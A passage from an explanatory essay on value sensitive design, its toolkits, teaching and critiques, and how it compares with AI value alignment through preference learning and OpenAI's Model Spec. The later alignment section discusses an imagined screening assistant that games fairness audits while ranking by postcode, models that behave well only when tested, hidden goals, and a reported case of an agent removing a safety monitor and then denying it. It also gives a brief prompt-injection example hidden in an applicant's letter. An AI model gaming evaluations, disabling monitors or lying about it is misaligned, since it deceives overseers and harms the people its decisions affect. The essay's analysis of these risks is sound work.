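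Seventeen early-career AI researchers, 11 of them master's students, took part in four online workshops. They first matched Nokia's 20 cards to the list of 13 values from value sensitive design (VSD). They agreed with Sadek and colleagues on 17 cards, and the team concluded that the values of VSD and responsible AI align "to a great extent".

That conclusion is too strong, because the 85% agreement shows only that two groups of people read the cards in a similar way. The final matching used only six of VSD's 13 values, mostly accountability and trust. Participants had trouble with calmness and courtesy, and four of them saw these as by-products rather than primary concerns. VSD's list also lacks transparency, and Sadek and colleagues suggest updating the list.

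Participants then used each toolkit to plan a responsible health chatbot. They came up with 153 ideas using Nokia's 20 cards and 77 using MIT's seven, or about eight ideas per Nokia card and 11 per MIT card. In their comments, they preferred Nokia's open-ended questions for team discussions and MIT's examples for learning alone. They complained that Nokia's tool praised whatever they typed. One participant was tired of being asked "have you considered this?" about things they hadn't had time to consider.

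From these results, Sadek and colleagues derived six guidelines for toolkit makers:

- Use open-ended questions to encourage collaboration.
- Build empathy with examples, case studies and explicit mentions of stakeholders.
- Let people return to the toolkit at different stages of a project.
- Respond to what users actually write.
- Produce a record that the team can save and share.
- Build human values into the recommendations, so that users have less to think about.

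The last guideline is at odds with VSD, which holds that designers should think about values explicitly. Sadek and colleagues intend it to help developers who aren't yet able or willing to do that, and say that training is still necessary. It may be a realistic concession to deadlines, but a developer who follows good defaults without noticing the values behind them isn't practising VSD.

A newer guide keeps more of the method. Dullaert and Lämmerhirt (2026), in *Guide for co-creation of ethical software*, wrote it for Waag Futurelab, a Dutch research organisation. They set out six steps:

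1. Define the scope and the case.
2. Identify the stakeholders.
3. Understand their values.
4. Analyse those values.
5. Find the tensions between them.
6. Design interventions.

Steps three to five are roughly what Microsoft's form lacks. The paper also fits VSD into the ordinary cycle of software development. After each round of building, people test a prototype, and the team uses what it learns about their values to write the next set of design requirements.

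Their worked example is Mobifree, an EU-funded project to develop mobile software that depends less on Google and other large companies. It involved civil servants, app developers, humanitarian aid workers and young adults, and its products included an operating system, app stores and chat apps. The software's makers were project partners, so the researchers could take their findings directly to people who could change the code. The makers were also already committed to privacy and digital freedom, so a company that earns its money from personal data would be a harder test.

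VSD probably also influenced IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Sarah Spiekermann, who helped lead the work on the standard, co-wrote the Leiden challenge on industry with four others. Engineers who follow the standard identify stakeholders, draw out the values at stake and turn them into requirements, a sequence familiar from VSD. But Spiekermann has her own approach, value-based engineering, and the standard also draws on several traditions of moral philosophy, so it is unclear how much influence VSD had.

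### In the classroom

*Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) describes how teachers can use VSD with engineering and design students. All six authors have taught values-based design in the United States or Europe. They recommend starting with Friedman, Kahn and Borning's overview chapter, and suggest a 2015 handbook edited by van den Hoven and others for examples in areas from fashion to water management. Teachers can also find material at the University of Washington's VSD lab and the Delft Design for Values Institute.

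The largest set of teaching resources comes from Value Sensitive Design in Higher Education (VASE), a European project for university design and development programmes. It has 28 teaching activities with matching assessments, covering ethics and values, designers and stakeholders, and technology and design. Northeastern University in the United States has its own step-by-step process, *VSD in Practice*.

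Gammon and colleagues work through three exercises using Friedman's office "window", the screen that showed a live view of a public plaza. In the first, students list each stakeholder group's benefits and harms, much as Microsoft's teams do, but add a column for the group's key values. The list includes the research team as a stakeholder with its own values.

The second exercise is the values hierarchy, a technique from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Students break a value down into norms and then turn the norms into design requirements. For the value of productivity, one norm is that workers should have fresh air, which leads to the requirement that the window should open. A plasma screen can't open, so within a few minutes students have found a conflict between the product and the value that was supposed to justify it.

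For the third exercise, they pick one of 32 Envisioning Cards. "The Long Now" has them sketch how people will use the technology at five-year intervals, and "Choosing Not to Use" has them consider who can refuse. For example, people crossing the plaza can't switch off the camera, though office workers might be able to switch off the screen.

Gammon and colleagues say that most courses can't cover all of VSD, and that the empirical part is especially hard because students have few chances to survey real stakeholders or see a design in use. Many students will therefore learn VSD mainly as a desk exercise, and Microsoft's form allows its teams to use it the same way.

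Assessment is also difficult, because teachers want to know about students' attitudes and decisions as well as their knowledge. Gammon and colleagues suggest that students could analyse the possible consequences of a design in a final assignment, write a report on value tensions partway through the course, record a video about how their views have changed, or review each other's stakeholder analyses as professional designers would. These are sensible ways to grade students, but they don't measure whether the teaching works. To measure that, someone would have to compare students who took such a course with similar students who didn't, preferably after a few years in a job. Gammon and colleagues don't make such a comparison, and support their case with arguments and worked examples instead.

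### Power and evaluation

Graduates who want to use VSD at work may not be able to. Gammon and colleagues warn that graduates' coworkers may never have heard of it, and that a company may see time spent on values as time taken from making a profit. They suggest teaching students to act as advocates for values, find allies such as a company's ethics staff, organise with others and judge when to resist. Students could practise these skills through role-play.

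The most serious objection to what Microsoft did is that a stakeholder table gives the people listed in it no say over the product, and the employees who fill it in may not have much either. Microsoft's form can affect decisions, since sensitive uses go to a central office and teams need their organisation's approval before starting development. But everyone who decides works for the company or its customers. Northeastern's process requires teams to look for "choice points" where they have "the mandate, control, or power to intervene", so they at least find out early what they can change.

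Friedman and colleagues report that the workshop group on power, which included VSD developers Borning and Nathan, wrote that VSD's theory and projects "have not directly addressed the issue of power". Many projects had assumed that company policies or the law would support doing the right thing. The group proposed borrowing a theory of power from other fields, developing ways to trace power during a project and in its results, and training designers to take responsibility for it. It also wanted researchers to say when forces outside the team made a change impossible. The group posed most of these ideas as questions for later research, and it didn't suggest giving stakeholders a vote or a veto.

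Researchers hold some of the power because they decide whom to ask. Gammon and colleagues make this criticism of the plaza study, which carefully compared the people watching with the people being watched but recruited both groups on a university campus. In the United States, the communities that live with the most surveillance are often elsewhere. As an alternative, Gammon and colleagues point to Zolyomi's research on university teamwork, in which she and her colleagues interviewed autistic students and disability staff instead of lecturers and other students. The interviews brought out values including social comfort and freedom from stigma, which a study of the majority could easily have missed.

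Friedman wrote the challenge on evaluation with the philosopher Pieter Vermaas. Early projects such as the cookie browser were proofs of concept. They write that the questions now are how to design for values well and "what are the impacts?" They propose a shared collection of case studies that includes failures, which design researchers seldom publish. They also propose checking each project against its own aims and, when one falls short, trying to find out whether the method or an unskilled designer was at fault.

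For VSD as a whole, they suggest four strategies: show that it works in many fields, show that stakeholders find its results more acceptable than those of ordinary design, apply it where ordinary design has failed, and convince particular audiences that it works. The second is the most useful because it compares VSD with ordinary design. The last is a publicity goal, since an audience can be convinced that a method works when it doesn't.

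Friedman and colleagues chose challenges on which they expected substantial progress within ten years, and the workshop's tenth anniversary was in November 2026. Industry has more guidance than it did in 2016, including Microsoft's form and the Waag guide. Evaluation has moved more slowly. Microsoft published a blank template and an example set in an imaginary hospital, and Sadek and colleagues tested toolkits on a fictional chatbot. To show that the stakeholder table changes products, a company would have to publish completed assessments and describe what its teams built differently because of them.

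## How does value sensitive design relate to value alignment in AI safety?

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and judged the autonomy of AI systems to be one of the most prominent reasons for concern about value alignment. The more freely a system acts, the more often it encounters situations that nobody anticipated. Value sensitive design started from a different concern, that designers fail to consider people.

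| | Value sensitive design | Value alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people shape | A product and the setting in which people use it | The behaviour of an AI model or agent |
| Whose values count | Those of direct and indirect stakeholders | Often those of the company, its customers and the people who rate answers |
| How values become requirements | Designers and stakeholders reason their way from a value to a feature | The model learns from examples, ratings or written principles |
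| Which failure they fear | The product harms people its designers overlooked | The system pursues the wrong goal or resists correction |

These are tendencies, and some researchers work on both sides of the table.

### From a value to a requirement

On the VSD side, the clearest account of the third row is a paper from Delft, *Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020). It applies van de Poel's values hierarchy, the technique from the classroom exercise with the office window, to AI systems. In the paper's privacy example, stakeholders in a particular setting might take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Each of these norms then leads to something an engineer can build. For consent, people have to opt in. For confidentiality, the system uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting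 it.

None of these steps is a deduction, and the same three norms might be irrelevant in another setting. Each item in the hierarchy exists for the sake of the one above it, and van de Poel distinguishes four ways this can be true. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or something that removes an obstacle to it. If someone objects to a feature, the team can ask which of these purposes it was meant to serve and whether it does.

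Aizenberg and van den Hoven put four values from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights at the top of the hierarchy: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. They accept that other cultures may choose different values.

Value sensitive design may lead designers to automate less. Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagine a university that wants an algorithm to plan students' courses. The algorithm could match courses to grades and specialisms, but a human adviser also draws out interests that students didn't know they had and supports them when they are anxious. Designers who notice this may automate only part of the job.

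### From ratings to a score

A common way to align a language model is to train it on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to score answers so that the differences between scores predict the raters' choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The link between scores and choices is usually the logistic function. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the chance that a rater prefers A is

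1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

When two answers have equal scores, raters have a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance that they prefer the higher-scoring answer is about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 88% with a gap of 2. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means that raters would prefer the answer to its rivals, but the answer can still be bad.

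Nobody in this process has to say which value is at stake. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call such methods implicit because they rely on patterns in data. Explicit methods translate values into a form a machine can process, such as a utility function or logical rules. The Delft approach is closer to the explicit kind, but it produces a list of requirements for a whole product, including what the staff around it should do.

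### An invented example: screening tenants

Suppose a software company builds an assistant that reads rental applications and recommends tenants to landlords. In value sensitive design, the landlord is a direct stakeholder and the applicant an indirect one, even though the applicant has more to lose.

A VSD team would list the rental applicant as a stakeholder at the start, along with the children who would live with her. It would interview applicants, including some whom landlords had turned down. If several said that an agency had refused them because of someone else's debt without telling them why, the team could start from the value of fairness, adopt the norm that applicants can correct mistakes, and require the assistant to show applicants any record that counts against them before a landlord sees the recommendation.

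A team using value sensitive design (VSD) can still overlook the rejected applicant's interests. Rejected applicants are hard to find because landlords have little reason to keep in touch with them, so the team may interview current tenants instead. And if the landlords say the delay costs them rent, no rule in VSD requires the company to side with the applicant.

Now suppose the company instead uses preference learning and asks landlords to compare two ways of handling a doubtful application. Answer A rejects it in one sentence, while answer B tells the applicant what the problem is and invites a correction. If 88% of the landlords prefer A, its score is 2 points higher than B's. The landlords only read about the applicant, so her interests affect the scores only as far as the landlords care about them.

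If half the raters had been tenants, and 88% of those tenants had preferred B, the overall split would have been even and the gap would have been zero. The result therefore depends on who the raters are. A gap of zero also misrepresents what these people think, because it makes two groups that sharply disagree look like one group with no preference. A VSD team would have recorded the disagreement as a value tension and had to address it.

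### The applicant in OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies also align models with written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The Spec now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

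OpenAI still uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between instructions. In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) put its own fixed rules first, then its adjustable rules, then application developers' instructions, and then users' instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

In the invented example, the software company is the developer and the landlord is the user. The applicant has no rank. Her letter reaches the model as quoted material, which by default carries no authority. Otherwise, an applicant could get a recommendation by hiding "recommend this person" in her letter. If the company let her chat with the assistant directly, she would become a user, but the developer's instructions would still outrank hers.

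Friedman's ideas enter AI alignment in other ways. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected", and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. One of OpenAI's red lines, which Mowshowitz says the company kept, rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". For example, the assistant should refuse a landlord who tells it to reject applicants from an ethnic group.

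Other protections are weaker. OpenAI now lets users override the principle on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before, although Mowshowitz notes that this change may make no practical difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow these rules.

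The model is supposed to consider the applicant, but the Spec gives her no say in the decision. Constantin reports that OpenAI asks the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. If an applicant knew that OpenAI's model had led to her rejection, she could respond.

### Two kinds of failure

Safety researchers can object that attention to stakeholders doesn't address the problem they consider most dangerous. Suppose the VSD team interviews hundreds of applicants, agrees on fair rules and trains the assistant to follow them, rewarding it when auditors find its explanations fair. Even if the team does all this well, the assistant may learn to write explanations that auditors like while it ranks people by postcode. It would then have learned something other than what the team wanted, and more interviews would not reveal this, because the team already knows what the applicants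 value.

A more capable system might also behave well only when it detects a test. Some of these concerns are no longer hypothetical. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent of the company's got rid of a safety monitor and later denied it. The revised Spec has a new section with instructions for the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and VSD has no counterpart to it. VSD's technical investigations can include examining a system's workings, but most of its methods are ways of learning about people.

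VSD's defenders can grant all of this and ask what happens if alignment succeeds. Suppose the assistant is honest, accepts correction and does exactly what each landlord wants. Many landlords don't want tenants with an eviction on record, however old. If most landlords in a city use the assistant, one eviction ten years ago could keep a family out of almost every flat there. No landlord asked for that result, and nobody could see it from a single conversation. The assistant might advise a landlord to look at the circumstances, but if it follows her instructions, it will let her decide.

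The second argument is stronger for a product like this one because it depends only on ordinary software and ordinary landlords. The first becomes stronger as systems act with less supervision, and VSD has no answer to it.

### Who ranks the values?

Critics have long complained that VSD requires designers to identify values without specifying which should take priority. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that without an ethical theory, designers can't distinguish what stakeholders want from what is morally right. If most landlords and neighbours wanted to keep out families on benefits, for example, a survey could record that preference but couldn't establish whether acting on it would be right.

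Borning and Michael Muller criticised VSD from another direction in 2012. According to *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), Borning and Muller wanted VSD to tone down its claims about universal values and pay more attention to particular situations. It is hard to satisfy both criticisms, because a theory firm enough to justify overruling the landlords is likely to make universal claims.

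One response is to take the missing ethical commitments from an outside source. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argued that VSD's practitioners should pair it with an ethical theory. Aizenberg and van den Hoven use the EU Charter, whose values have the political backing of member states, whether or not philosophers agree with them. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, recommend combining a list of values with stakeholder consultation. A list may omit a value that matters locally, while stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words, or the team may not find the right stakeholders.

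These replies help decide which values to include, but not what to do when the applicant's dignity conflicts with the landlord's freedom. To resolve such conflicts, VSD still depends on clever design and discussion.

Alignment doesn't resolve conflicts between people's values much better than value sensitive design does. In preference learning, the ranking depends on how many raters prefer each option, which is roughly a majority vote among the people the company hired. Tzeng and Dignum call combining different people's values "fundamentally a normative and social choice problem", one that optimisation alone can't solve. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions instead of ranking values. In *our approach to the model spec*, the company explains that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up "adjudicating morality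 at a very broad level".

That is a serious reason for restraint, but the order of authority is also a moral choice, and in the tenant example it favours the landlord. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Alignment at least always produces a decision, because the model has to answer, but it may be harder to find out afterwards which value the model overrode.

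### Work that joins the two

Umbrello and van de Poel addressed the problem that learning systems pose for VSD. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select returns for closer inspection. The designers want it to be unbiased, so they remove ethnicity from the data, and then postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call this bias emergent, because it arises from how the system learned, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it. They say a system that keeps learning can "disembody" the values its designers built in.

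They propose three changes to VSD:

- Use seven existing principles for socially beneficial AI, such as testing a system in small steps before wide release, as the norms in the middle of the values hierarchy.
- Separate the values a design should respect from those it should actively promote, and take the latter from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.
- Continue the process for the whole life of the product, so that the team can monitor it and redesign it when its effects change.

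The third change matters most for the comparison with alignment because it shifts VSD from planning a product to supervising one. But monitoring works only if the people doing it can see what has gone wrong, so it would fail if a system concealed its behaviour. They also suggest having the tax algorithm optimise for fairness as well as for catching fraud, which is close to what an alignment researcher might propose.

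Hua Shen and colleagues coined the term "bidirectional" alignment for efforts to adapt people to AI as well as AI to people. According to Kwon and colleagues, this work includes teaching people about AI, encouraging them to think critically about it, and studying how they work with it.

Kwon and colleagues draw on both VSD and alignment in their study of prayer. Eight Korean Christians kept diaries of their prayers for two weeks, and the researchers used these to identify what mattered to them. They then showed 21 people four imaginary AI systems for assisting prayer. Participants considered a genuine connection to the divine crucial, and many felt that the mere presence of AI weakened it. The researchers concluded that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice, which raters cannot express if they can only compare two AI-written prayers.

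The 172-paper review by McKinlay and colleagues covers the alignment literature more broadly. They searched the Scopus database for English-language computer science papers up to November 2023 and found 734. Screening and a search of bibliographies left 172. One researcher coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of these papers, then coded 85 of them in full. The team identified six themes, including the values themselves, teamwork between people and AI, and the design of value-aligned systems, which covers stakeholders and testing. They define value alignment as an "ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that puts abstract values into practice in varied contexts and balances the conflicting demands of different groups. A VSD researcher could accept most of this definition, apart from the mention of agents.

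But similar ideas don't show that one field learned from the other. Duties to third parties are familiar from law and medicine, so OpenAI could have arrived at "care" without reading Friedman. Citations are better evidence. Tzeng and Dignum cite Friedman and her colleagues for the practice of identifying the values of direct and indirect stakeholders. The review's theme of human-agent teamwork draws most heavily on three papers, one of them by van de Poel.

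This shows that VSD has reached academic research on alignment, particularly work on agents and design. It doesn't show whether the leading AI safety papers cite VSD, because the review left out preprints, where AI companies publish much of their safety research, and excluded AI governance papers from full coding.

### Friedman on AI

Friedman described her concerns about AI in her December 2023 conversation with Hendrix. They were the concerns of a designer and a citizen, and she didn't mention systems with goals of their own.

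Friedman judged responsibility by what engineers know at the time. People rightly suspect negligence if a building designed to withstand a magnitude 6 earthquake collapses in a magnitude 3, but a collapse in a magnitude 9 is a tragedy if nobody knows how to build for that. By this standard, an AI company is at fault when it ignores a known remedy, and the standard rises as methods improve. Friedman thought that methods for finding bias were "at the very beginning". She wanted more investment in them, and ways for people who never use a system to report harm from it without technical skill. She also compared AI to a bridge, which engineers keep inspecting for cracks after it opens.

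The standard works less well for the failures that safety researchers fear. If nobody knows how to detect a hidden goal in an AI system, a resulting disaster would count as a tragedy under the standard, even though the company might have been negligent to release the system at all.

Friedman worried about language models making people's writing and thinking more alike, partly because she imagined the technology in very wide use over several generations. Young people who grow up with the same few systems may absorb one way of thinking without noticing, and other ways may disappear. Tests of a model's individual answers would be unlikely to detect this effect, because each answer could be good on its own.

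She also objected to describing AI as a weightless "cloud", since it depends on servers, cables, minerals, energy and cooling water, and the equipment wears out and needs replacing. When she was an undergraduate, nuclear engineers told her they would solve the radioactive waste problem within ten years, but decades later the waste was still in the ground. She asked whether societies should come to depend on AI before anyone has solved its material problems, and doubted that the people in charge of AI were asking such questions seriously.

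She argued for slowing the release of new systems because they can now spread faster than people can think them through. Someone can have an idea in the afternoon, release it worldwide by seven the next morning, and have perhaps hundreds of thousands of users by five that evening. Older technologies took time to make and distribute, which left people time to think. "Where is there time for wisdom in that?" she asked. Since people can't easily learn to think faster, she saw a case for regulation that substantially slows the spread of new systems, though she said she didn't know what rules of thumb it should follow.
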